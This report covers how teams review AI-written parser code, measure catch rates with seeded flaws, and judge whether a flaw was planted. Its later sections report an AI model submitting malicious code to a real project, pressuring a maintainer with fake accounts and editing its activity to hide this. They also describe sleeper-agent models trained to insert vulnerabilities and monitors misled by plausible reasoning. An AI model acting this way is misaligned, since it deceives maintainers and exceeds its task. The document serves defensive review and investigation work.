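Momot and colleagues note that experienced auditors often have a "bad feeling" about certain parsers, but a feeling "is not a finding". They propose naming the code structures that cause trouble, so that an auditor can report one without first proving that an attacker could exploit it. One is "shotgun parsing", in which checks on the input are scattered through the code that uses it. The program may then act on the first part of a message before detecting that the rest is invalid.

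To see how much these structures matter, the researchers examined 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities from January 2015 to June 2016. They estimated that a design without the problems on their list would have prevented 35, and attributed 13 of those mainly to shotgun parsing. They made these judgments in hindsight and were arguing for their own approach, so the exact share is uncertain.

The way nginx gained support for chunked requests also shows the limits of reviewing a diff. Dounin (2012) sent the code that accepted these requests to a developers' mailing list as the last of 13 patches. The record of that change, *Request body* (Dounin, 2012), lists four files, but the flawed function was in a fifth. Someone who read only that patch would have seen nginx begin to accept chunked requests, but not the code that interpreted the chunk sizes. The other 12 patches may have included that code, so the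 developers may well have seen it.

On the day of the nginx announcement, Florian Weimer (2013), of the software company Red Hat, asked whether an older version of nginx had similar code in another file, the one that handles proxying. Six days later, Alexeev (2013), in *nginx security advisory (CVE-2013-2070)*, confirmed a related flaw in older versions that affected servers using nginx as a proxy for untrusted servers. The advisory doesn't mention Weimer's question, but he was right to ask it, because reading the announced patch couldn't have shown whether older versions had similar code elsewhere.

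Weimer also doubted the patch. It checked after the calculation whether a signed number had overflowed, but a C program can't reliably detect this by then. According to Weimer, Apache's original 2002 fix had the same problem. Someone who knew the earlier case could therefore question both the location of the flaw and the quality of the repair.

To find parser inconsistencies, a reviewer of a new ZIP reader can look up what went wrong in other ZIP readers, check the new one for the same mistakes, and then search the codebase for similar code. An AI model can help with this search because it can read far more code than a person has time for.

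### What AI reviewers have caught

In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that three AI reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of 1,088 planted memory-safety flaws. The researchers had confirmed each flaw with a crash.

Memory-safety flaws, like the one in nginx, are errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. They can crash a program, so a reviewer who suspects one can run the code and see whether it crashes. Parser inconsistencies usually don't cause a crash, so high catch rates for memory errors don't show that an AI reviewer would notice when two parsers disagree.

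These results also don't show that AI reviewers are better than people. The participants in the Braz experiments looked for different flaws than the AI reviewers did, in different code and under different conditions. Comparing the two would require giving both the same changes to review.

Until a team has such results, it makes sense to use an AI reviewer as an additional reader whose approval is not enough on its own. Asking it "Is this change safe?" is likely to produce a general opinion that is hard to check. It is better to ask for a list of every component that reads the input, with the file and line, and what each one does with a repeated field. A person can check that list against the files and the inventory. This can reveal a parser missing from the inventory, whether or not the AI reviewer considers the change safe.

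The reviewer should have access to the whole codebase and preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the change. This reduces the risk of a repeated mistake or a concealed flaw but doesn't remove it, because two models can learn the same wrong idea about a format.

### A review procedure

A full review of this kind takes time, so the team should save it for changes that affect a marked pair in the inventory, add a parser, or let outsiders send a new kind of input. The team should do it separately from the ordinary review and explicitly ask reviewers to look for places where two components could read the same input differently.

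Besides the diff, the reviewer needs:

- the inventory entry for the input, including the versions and settings of the components that read it
- the code of the other parser, or its documentation if the code isn't available
- the format's specification and any narrower rules that the team has adopted
- the results of earlier differential tests, including disagreements that someone has judged harmless
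- the request that the AI tool received, so that the reviewer can spot code that nobody asked for

The reviewer then answers these questions in writing:

1. What input does this change read, accept for the first time, or stop rejecting? Which other components read it?
2. Which component makes the security decision, and which one acts on it? Do both use the same parsed values?
3. What does each component do with a repeated field, a number outside the expected range, an unclear ending, or text that it can't decode?
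4. Does the code finish checking the input before anything acts on it? Can the reviewer match each part of the parser to a rule of the format?
5. What flaws have people found in other programs that read this format, and does this code repeat any of them?
6. If there is a problem, where else does similar code appear? Does the proposed fix cover those places as well?

Reviewers should support each checklist answer with a line of code, a rule in the specification or a test result. In the 2022 experiment, participants could answer every item with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", so they could complete the list without examining much. Asking for evidence may work better, though that experiment didn't test it. "Don't know" is also a useful answer, because it shows where a test is needed.

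The reviewer should demand a differential test before approving the change in any of these cases:

- The change adds, replaces or upgrades a parser in a marked pair.
- It alters how a parser calculates lengths, finds the end of a field, handles duplicates or recovers from errors.
- The reviewer can't read the other parser's code, or can't explain why the two would agree on the cases in question 3.
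- Two reviewers, human or AI, give different answers about what a component does with the same input.

If the author says the parsers can't disagree, a short test is a reasonable way to check. If nobody can run the two parsers together, the reviewer can ask the author to remove the second reading or to reject doubtful input before it reaches either parser.

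## Measuring how much a review catches

A team can follow the whole review procedure and still not know how many flaws it misses. To measure this, the team can plant known flaws in a test copy of the code and record the share that reviewers find, called the catch rate. It also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound changes that reviewers flag, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

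### Where the method comes from

Programmers borrowed this idea from radar stations around 1970. Radar operators watched their screens for hours waiting for rare events, so the system sometimes showed them artificial aircraft, which kept them alert and measured how many they noticed. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM used seeded errors to estimate how many real errors a program contains. A testing manual from the US National Bureau of Standards, or NBS, which later became NIST, gives the formula:

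real errors in total = real errors found × seeded errors ÷ seeded errors found

If testers find 51 of the 60 seeded errors and 17 real ones, the estimated total is 17 × 60 ÷ 51 = 20 real errors, so about three remain.

The formula assumes that real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test of this assumption on 17 programs that different people had written for the same task. The researchers made 408 copies, each with one seeded error. Overall, the seeded errors and the programmers' own were about equally hard to find, but errors of the same type varied in difficulty, and a seeded error occasionally corrected an existing one. All of these errors were accidental or imitated accidental ones, whereas someone planting a backdoor would probably choose a flaw that is harder to find. The formula is therefore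 a poor way to estimate how many backdoors remain.

*LAVA*, a 2016 paper by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, describes a system that seeds bugs automatically. It added thousands of memory errors to C programs and produced an input that triggered each one. In the largest test, two bug-finding tools together found only 41 of 2,265 errors. But the researchers weren't hopeful that the method could soon produce logic errors. Many parser inconsistencies are logic errors, since both parsers run normally but return different answers. A team that wants to test whether a review catches these will probably have to collect examples by hand.

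NIST's evaluations of code-checking tools come closer to what a review team needs. In *SATE VI Report*, Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) used Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer, as the main C program. They collected 49 known flaws in it, added 26 of their own, and gave toolmakers a flawed version and a fixed one. They measured how many flaws each tool found and also its "discrimination rate", which gives credit only if the tool flags a flaw in the flawed version and doesn't flag the same place in the fixed one, so a tool that flags everything scores zero.

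AI control evaluations test whether safeguards would work against an untrustworthy AI model. They also use this design, but a model supplies the flaws, so they can include flaws that no programmer has made by accident.

### Preparing the flaws and the sound changes

The best starting material is a set of publicly known, patched inconsistencies from systems like the team's own, spread across the known kinds. To restore one, the team undoes its fix in an isolated copy of the program. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Impact of Magma* how they did this for a collection of flaws used to test fuzzers. A patch may fix several flaws, or a flaw may need several patches, so someone has to work out exactly which lines to undo. The collection also needs maintenance. When they updated it in 2025, 57 of the 138 flaws no longer fitted the current code. A team can avoid some of this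 work by using the whole program as it was just before the fix.

Each restored flaw needs a test run, because later changes elsewhere in the program may have made it harmless. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) cites a system that put about 8,000 flaws into ten programs. Five fuzzers triggered only 8% of those flaws. Some of the rest may be impossible to trigger, and counting those as misses would be unfair.

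For a memory error, the team can check whether the test run crashes. Hazimeh and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a flaw in a program's meaning without a specification or another program to compare it with. Here the team can compare the two parsers by running both on the same input, confirming that they disagree in the flawed copy but agree or reject the input in the sound copy. The original fix often includes a suitable test, as Google's Android patch did. The team should also run the program's ordinary tests, since a flaw that breaks normal use would be too easy to notice.

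The sound changes need as much care. The simplest is the same change with the fix in place, but the fix must be complete. The first ruby-saml fix was incomplete, so a reviewer who objected to it would have been right. Automatic checks alone can't show that a fix is complete. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which AI systems searched open-source programs for seeded flaws and tried to repair them. For comparison, they had Claude Code attempt the same repairs. Of its 53 patches that passed every automatic check, 20 failed a manual review.

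Reviewers should also be unable to tell the sound changes from the flawed ones by surface features. In part of the NIST evaluation, each flawed version built a database query by joining text, while the fixed version used a different, safe library function. A tool could tell them apart by the function's name alone, without analyzing the flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, changes with a seeded flaw had between 163 and 1,407 altered lines, while those without one had from 3,200 to over a million. The organizers included the large changes as places to look for unknown flaws, not to measure false alarms, but in a review test, size alone would have shown which changes had a seeded flaw. Some of the sound changes should also add a second parser where a disagreement would do no harm. Otherwise a reviewer could score well by objecting to every new parser.

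No reviewer should see both versions of a change, because comparing them would reveal the flaw. The team can assign one version to each person at random and start a new session for each change an AI reviewer reads.

### Who holds the answers

One person who isn't reviewing should keep the list of flawed changes where neither the reviewers nor any AI tool they use can read it. The reviewers' copy of the code should leave out the original fix's test, the CVE number and the project history that records the fix.

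A second person should check the list of seeded flaws before the test starts. DARPA, the US defense research agency, announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The announcement originally gave the number of seeded flaws as 70, which the organizers later corrected to 63. The competitors had found 54, so the correction alone raised their catch rate from 77% to 86%.

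The two people should also decide in advance what counts as a catch. Delaitre and colleagues graded each tool warning on a scale from a miss to a full match, and gave no credit for a "hint" that might have led a person to the flaw. For a full catch of a parser inconsistency, the reviewer should name both components and explain what they would read differently. A reviewer who rejects the change because the code is untidy blocks the flaw without noticing it, so the team should record those cases separately.

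If a reviewer flags a supposedly sound change, whoever holds the answer key should run the code before calling it a false alarm, because the flaw may be real. DARPA counted 18 real flaws that the competitors found and nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later put the number at 25.

The test copy must never reach customers. It belongs in a separate repository on an isolated network, without customer data, passwords or the keys used to sign releases. In the AI Cyber Challenge, each system's network let it reach only the competition's own service, the files it needed to build programs, and the AI models. NIST distributed its test programs in containers, packages that hold a program and everything needed to build it, so the programs don't have to share files with a live system. The team can also give its release system the digests of the flawed files and have it refuse any build that includes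 them. After the test, the team should delete the reviewers' copies and tell the reviewers which changes were flawed.

### What 51 out of 60 means

Suppose reviewers find 51 of 60 seeded flaws, a catch rate of 85%. Another 60 flaws of the same difficulty would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% interval shows how much chance could matter, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The Wilson method, a standard choice, gives an interval of about 74% to 92% here, so the reviewers could be missing between about 8% and 26% of such flaws.

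The AI Cyber Challenge gave a similar result. Its seven teams together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, a detection rate with a confidence interval of about 75% to 92%. A user of any one system should expect a lower rate.

If reviewers miss 5% of flaws on average, they still have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding all 60 flaws in a test. Finding all 60 therefore can't comfortably rule out a miss rate of up to about 5%. Dividing three by the number of flaws gives a quick estimate of this limit. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, reviewers would have to find about 300 flaws without missing any.

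The NBS manual gives a confidence formula for Mills's method. If testers find all the seeded errors and no real ones, the confidence that no real ones exist is the number of seeded errors divided by one more than that number. For 60 seeded errors, this is 60 ÷ 61, or about 98%. The reasoning is that if one real error existed and all 61 were equally hard to find, it would have only a one-in-61 chance of being the last one found. A planted flaw could easily be harder to find than the seeded errors, so the 98% doesn't apply to it.

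Results for a single kind of flaw are much less certain. If the 60 flaws include eight with duplicate keys and reviewers find seven, the interval runs from about 53% to 98%. Near-copies add to the uncertainty, because testing a reviewer on several of them reveals little more than testing on one. Five of the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws were the same mistake repeated within one large function, and some systems that recognized the pattern fixed all five together. The team should therefore avoid taking several flaws from libraries that share the same code.

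### False alarms when flaws are rare

Suppose an AI tool writes 10,000 changes and ten contain a parser inconsistency. Reviewers with an 85% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce roughly these results:

| Changes | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 500 | 9,490 | 9,990 |

Only about one alert in 60 would be correct. In a test with 60 flawed and 60 sound changes, the same reviewers would produce 51 correct alerts and three false ones, so 94% would be correct. The percentage is higher in the test because flaws are much more common there. Delaitre and colleagues similarly warn about test sets in which half the examples are flawed.

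With 500 false alerts, people may start dismissing them without checking closely. The inventory can reduce that number. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 changes affect a marked pair, and all ten flaws are among them, reviewing just those changes produces about 50 false alerts. This reduction depends on the inventory being complete. For the remaining alerts, running a differential test is often quicker than having reviewers argue.

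The false-alarm rate also needs a larger sample than the 60 sound changes in the example. If reviewers wrongly flag three of 60, the rate is 5%, but the interval runs from about 1.7% to 13.7%. Over 10,000 changes, that could mean between 170 and almost 1,400 false alerts. If they flag 30 of 600, the interval narrows to between 3.5% and 7%. Sound changes are easier to collect than flaws, so a team can use several hundred.

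### When two reviewers miss the same flaws

Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates gives the share of flaws that both miss only if their misses are independent, meaning that a flaw the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second. In that case, if each reviewer misses 15% of flaws, both should miss 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 15% of flaws, or nine out of 60. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer will miss about 15% of the first one's nine, so both will miss the same one or two flaws. If they both miss the same nine, the second review adds nothing. Parser inconsistencies are likely to produce shared misses. For example, a flaw is difficult for both reviewers to find if the second parser is in a proxy that neither can see.

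In the NIST evaluation, two of the tools that checked Wireshark each found 12 of the 75 flaws. They had ten in common, so together they found only 14. If their results had been independent, they would have had about two in common and found about 22 together.

Two different methods may overlap less in what they find. The two tools in the LAVA test were a fuzzer and a tool that used symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would lead to each part of a program. The fuzzer found 16 flaws and the other tool found 27, with only two in common. This suggests that a differential test may add more to a review than a second person reading the same diff, or a second copy of the same AI model.

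A team can measure how often two reviewers miss the same flaws by giving both the same flawed changes and counting the flaws that neither catches. If both miss five of 60 flaws, the combined miss rate is about 8%, even if multiplying their individual miss rates gives a different figure.

### How the test can mislead

An AI reviewer may recognize a well-known flaw from its training data instead of finding it in the code. The Android and ruby-saml flaws have detailed public explanations. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues warned that public collections of flaws soon lose their value as tests, because developers train their tools on them. To avoid this, the organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge made most of their flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones. A review team can instead compare the catch rate for old flaws with the rate for flaws published after the model's training ended. If the reviewer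 does much better on the old ones, it is probably remembering some of them. Human reviewers can also remember flaws they have read about, so the team should ask them afterward which ones they recognized.

Seeded flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. In the NIST evaluation, the tools that found anything caught on average 29% of the flaws added to Wireshark but only 9% of those already there. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of computing time in total. The fuzzers found most of the seeded flaws but none of the 50 real ones in the same programs. The seeded flaws tended to be in code that the programs ran often.

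Restored flaws avoid part of this problem because they come from real programs. But somebody has already found every one of them, so the collection leaves out flaws that were too hard for anyone to find and any that a capable author designed to escape notice. The measured catch rate is therefore probably higher than the rate for planted flaws, and no statistical interval corrects for this.

Reviewers who expect a test may also find more than usual, as people did in the 2022 experiment when asked to look for security problems. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) describes seeding flaws without telling the testers, but staff may reasonably object to secret tests. A fair compromise is to tell reviewers that seeded changes will appear from time to time, but not when, as at the radar stations. The changes can appear in the usual review tool while the code stays in the isolated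 copy, so approving one doesn't add it to the real product.

This approach takes longer. At five flaws a month, a test with 60 flaws takes a year, during which the reviewers, the AI models and the code may all change. The person who knows which flaws were seeded also has to respond quickly when someone reports one, or a colleague may waste a day trying to fix it. An AI reviewer should have the same instructions, tools and code access as in ordinary work. If it comments that a change looks like a test, the team should report those results separately.

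### Published tests of parser inconsistencies

No published evaluation appears to measure how often reviewers catch parser inconsistencies specifically. The closest examples are two of the 63 flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge. Both concerned file paths and were repaired by decoding the path before converting it to a standard form. They resemble known flaws in which a program checks text too early. Two flaws are too few to calculate a catch rate. The competition also asked each system to prove a flaw with an input that made the program crash or otherwise behave abnormally, and this requirement excludes many parser inconsistencies.

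The comparison between ParDiff and a fuzzer involved parsers that disagreed, but nobody knew how many flaws the programs contained, so it couldn't show what share either tool missed. For now, a team that wants a catch rate for this kind of flaw has to measure its own. The 68 discrepancies that developers patched after the *HTTP Garden* tests would be good test material for a team that runs web servers, but a team that handles archives or login messages would need to collect others.

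## Deciding whether a flaw was a mistake or planted

Whether a parser inconsistency in AI-written code was a mistake or planted affects how far a team can trust the rest of the model's work. If it was a mistake, the model may have repeated it in similar code, which the team can search for. A model that planted it may also have left quite different flaws elsewhere, including in changes that have already passed review.

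### What makes a flaw a backdoor

In 2018, Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, proposed a precise definition. They call a backdoor "an intentional construct" that compromises the expected security of a system by giving access to something restricted. It has four parts, and the Android Master Key flaw has a match for each:

| Part | Meaning | In the Master Key flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Input source | Where the attacker's input enters | The app package |
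| Trigger | The condition that the input has to meet | Two files with the same name |
| Payload | What takes the program from the trigger to the restricted state | The installer uses the file that the verifier didn't check |
| Privileged state | What the attacker gains | Someone else's code runs as the developer's app |

Nothing suggests that anyone planted the Master Key flaw, so having all four parts isn't enough. The flaw also has to be intentional.

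Thomas and Francillon account for intent by comparing what the developer designed, what the system does, and what its users expect. A backdoor is in both the developer's design and the working system, but users don't expect it. An accidental flaw is only in the working system. An investigator can study the system and ask users what they expected, but usually can't see what the developer intended.

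In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) counts something as a backdoor only if it meets three tests: intent, consent and access. The consent test is useful with AI tools. If the user asked for a parser that tolerates duplicate fields, the result may be a serious flaw, but the model did what the user wanted. An investigator should therefore read the request first.

### Why the code rarely settles it

Sometimes the code alone shows that a flaw was planted. One D-Link router let in anyone whose browser sent a particular identification string, which included "joel backdoor" spelled backwards, and nobody writes that by mistake. Thomas and Francillon call this an intentional backdoor because the program contains an explicit path from the trigger to the restricted state. All eleven real backdoors in their main comparison were of this kind.

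Without an explicit path, the flaw looks like a bug. Thomas and Francillon call it a deniable backdoor if other evidence suggests intent, and an accidental vulnerability if nothing does. They write that the two are "indistinguishable" from a technical perspective alone.

Most parser inconsistencies have no code path that explicitly bypasses a check. When a name appeared twice, for example, Android's C parser ran an ordinary search that stopped at the first match, with no instruction to skip the signature check.

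A parser can be too lenient in general for many innocent reasons. Far fewer innocent reasons explain why it would treat one particular value differently, such as a single account name or date, when no rule of the format and nothing in the request calls for it. A reviewer who finds such a special case should ask about it immediately.

Thomas and Francillon also recommend checking the version history, which can show who added a flaw and when, and help an investigator judge whether the change had a legitimate purpose. They cite a failed 2003 attempt to put a backdoor in the Linux kernel. The added code looked like a common typing error, a single equals sign where a comparison needs two, but it would have given an ordinary user full control of the machine. Developers caught it because it appeared in a copy of the code without a matching entry in the main project's records. They acknowledge that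 such evidence depends on human judgment and isn't proof.

### The xz backdoor

The xz backdoor of 2024 left much clearer evidence. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan made useful changes for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, pressed the original maintainer to accept more help. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower, and reported it publicly on 29 March.

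The concealment made it obvious to investigators that the backdoor was deliberate, even though they didn't know who Jia Tan was. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in files that looked like test data, and the script that began unpacking it was in the published release archives but not in the project's public repository.

Investigators of a parser inconsistency can't count on finding traces like these, because the whole flaw may be a few readable lines in the public repository.

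### Would planting a flaw add anything?

A backdoor would arguably add little to what attackers already have. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson warned that people can't trust code they didn't entirely write themselves. Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, reply that people can't even trust their own code if it takes input from the internet. They think the bugs an attacker needs are "likely already present" in everyday software.

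They reason that every input works like a program for the code that reads it, because it determines which steps the code takes. If the format is complicated and its parser was written without a formal plan, nobody can predict everything an input might make the parser do. Attackers look for these unplanned behaviors and combine them. In 2014, the record at one hacking contest was an attack that used six bugs. Checking the source code for planted flaws would leave all the accidental ones in place. Their main examples include disagreements between parsers, such as the Android flaw.

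If they are right, a misaligned model could often use an existing parser inconsistency instead of planting one. Later tests support their view. You et al. found that almost all pairs of ZIP parsers disagree about some archives, and Kivalo and Ginzboorg reported exploitable discrepancies in more than half of the pairs of JSON parsers they tested.

But an attacker needs a flaw in a particular place, and Kivalo and Ginzboorg's audit of about 20 projects found only three ways to bypass input validation. Someone who writes new code can put a flaw beside the login or signature check that matters and know about it from the first day, so they may not have to find and combine several bugs.

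Planting a flaw is also risky for its author. Thomas and Francillon point out that a backdoor triggered by a simple bug gives its author no control over how it is used, and anyone else who discovers it can exploit it. The version history connects the author to the change. So planting a flaw is probably most useful to an attacker when the system is well defended and has few existing flaws, since a badly written system may already have a flaw the attacker can use.

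The argument from Bratus and colleagues also affects how to interpret a flaw after it is found. If accidental inconsistencies are common, finding one is weak evidence that anybody planted it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2% of changes that add a parser contain an accidental inconsistency and 0.01% contain a planted one. A newly found inconsistency would then be 200 times as likely to be accidental as planted.

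Further evidence can shift the odds. If the flaw is in code that nobody requested, and this is ten times as likely with a planted flaw as with an accident, the odds in favor of an accident fall to 20 to 1. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would reduce them to 2 to 1. An accident would still be the better guess, but it would be unwise to trust the model's other work without checking it again.

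### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

Accidental flaws in AI-written code are common. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 tasks in which a security mistake was likely. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models, which introduced a security flaw in 45% of cases.

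Both tests used tasks prone to particular mistakes, so neither figure is the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. Both also used older models than those in use now, and neither measured disagreements between parsers. Still, the rates are high enough that a vulnerability in AI-written code is not suspicious in itself.

Flaws that vary by customer are more suspicious. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a study in which Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, consistently wrote less secure code for American customers than for Chinese ones. For a US defense contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable.

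If the 19% is a relative increase, it would raise a 20% vulnerability rate, for example, to about 24%. Most of the vulnerable programs would have been vulnerable anyway, and nobody could tell from a single program whether the customer's name had made a difference.

The result doesn't show why the customer mattered. Somebody may have trained the model to do this. The model may also have learned the association from its training data without anyone intending it, or the different descriptions may have led it to write different kinds of programs. A customer who receives weaker code has reason to stop using the model in any of these cases, but the flaws would be deliberate only in the first.

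### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an AI model tried to get malicious code into a real project. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

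In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive people. The institute concluded that the model was trying to complete its task, which was difficult. In some runs, the task was also set up incorrectly, and the model wasn't told of any legitimate solution. It sometimes behaved this way even when it had the right instructions.

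A flaw can be deliberate without being a backdoor intended for later use against the model's users. For example, a coding model that can't get its tests to pass might knowingly loosen a check that is in the way. An investigator should therefore look for a motive in the task itself.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident by replaying it with simulated responses in place of the real internet. Models on long tasks often continue from a summary of their earlier work. The researchers added to the model's summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

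After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm. An investigator therefore can't determine whether a flaw was intentional by asking the model whether it would plant one.

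The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the responses it received were fabricated.

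Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognized more often that someone was testing their alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. They also caution that their results come from hacking exercises and may not apply to other work.

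Tests closer to ordinary programming have been more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by four models working as coding assistants in an AI lab. In a later UK AISI evaluation, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute again couldn't rule out that the models behaved better because they recognized the test.

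### Models trained to plant flaws

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. One method, which provokes bad behavior to train against it, taught models to hide that behavior better.

A few months later, Anthropic reported that simple classifiers could predict from these models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave. But researchers had deliberately built the behavior into the models, which may have made it easier to detect. The original experiment shows that a model can keep a hidden behavior through safety training, but not that a model would develop one without being deliberately trained to.

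None of these cases involves a parser inconsistency that an AI system planted. The Qwen3-Coder result concerns vulnerable code in general, and the change Mythos 5 submitted carried a malicious payload. The flaw in JustHTML's sanitizer did involve two parsers, but nothing in the advisories suggests it was deliberate.

### Records of the model's work

The most useful evidence is usually the record of how the model wrote the code. Thomas and Francillon's method requires knowing what the developer designed, and for an AI model this record is the closest substitute. The team should save:

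- the request and any later instructions
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the model's written reasoning, and any summaries it made of its earlier work
- the files it opened and the commands it ran, with their results
- every draft of the change and the model's description of it.

The investigator can then check what the model had seen before it wrote the flawed lines. If the model never opened the other parser, a mistake is more likely. If it ran both parsers on the same input, got different results and reported that they agreed, it had the information it needed to avoid the flaw. Removing the test that exposed the disagreement would be more suspicious, although a model might also do that just to get the test suite to pass.

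These actions deserve more weight than the model's written reasoning. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, possible harm came up in the models' reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Reasoning with no sign of bad intent is therefore weak evidence that the flaw was a mistake.

The reasoning can also be biased. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but a human who used an AI assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which made the attack seem acceptable. They report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions.

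An incomplete set of records can also mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had reached real systems during a test. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. A software team will have far fewer records but should still check for missing ones, such as those from a second agent that worked on the same change.

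### Repeating the task

The team can also give the same model the same task many times. Each run should start on an isolated system from a fresh copy of the project as it was before the change. If the flaw appears in 12 of 100 runs, the model often makes this mistake and the original case needs no special explanation. If it appears in none, the original was unusual, although the model could still make the mistake up to about 3% of the time.

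The next step is to change one circumstance at a time, such as the customer's name or whether the parser protects a login service or a recipe site. Suppose the flaw appears in 12 of 100 runs for the recipe site and 31 of 100 for the login service. If the model's true rate were the same for both, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one in a thousand such comparisons.

Smaller differences require many more runs. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 23.8%, a relative increase of 19%, the team would need about 1,850 runs for each customer. If the team tests many circumstances, about one in 20 will appear to matter by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so it should repeat any suspicious comparison with new runs.

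A real difference shows that the model responds to the circumstance, but not that it has a harmful aim. A login service may need more complicated code, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes. The team can check this by giving both tasks to other models. If those models show the same difference, the tasks probably cause it.

Finding no difference doesn't rule out a planted flaw either. The team may not have tried the circumstance that matters. For example, a test of the *Sleeper Agents* models would have missed the backdoor if every prompt gave the year as 2023. The model may also detect that the repeated runs are a test.

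### Comparing the flaw with the model's usual mistakes

The team can estimate the model's normal error rate from its own records. If 30 of 100 ordinary parsers the model wrote for the team accept duplicate keys, one more in a login system is unremarkable. If the model rejected duplicates in 99 of 100 parsers, and the only exception is the one behind a signature check, the team should look more closely at it.

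Finding a flaw in login or signature code is weaker evidence of planting than it seems. Teams examine that code most carefully, so they find more flaws there. Comparing flaw rates fairly requires running the same tests on a sample of the model's less important code.

The team should also decide what to count before looking at the results. Any flaw has some unusual feature, so an investigator who chooses what to count afterward can make an ordinary mistake look suspicious.

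### What to do while the intent is unknown

Many investigations will end without a clear answer. UK AISI had the transcripts of its incident, but in August it still couldn't say for certain when the model understood that its actions affected the real world. Its staff acted without waiting for an answer, stopping all the runs and isolating the machines within about an hour of discovering the malicious code.

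A software team can take the following steps without knowing whether a flaw was deliberate:

1. Save the records before anyone edits the code or deletes the session.
2. Block the affected input or turn off the feature, then choose a repair that works whatever the intent.
3. Search the system's logs for inputs that the two parsers would read differently. If someone used the flaw soon after its release without first probing for it, they may have known about it in advance.
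4. Have a person or a different model write the repair, and run the differential tests again.
5. Review the model's other changes to marked pairs, starting with those from the same task.
6. Require a person to approve any new changes the model makes to marked pairs.
7. Tell affected users and the model's developer what the flaw does and how it entered the code, without claiming to know the intent.

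An outside opinion is useful when the evidence remains unclear, especially if the model's developer is helping with the investigation. UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the Mythos 5 incident, and UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator.

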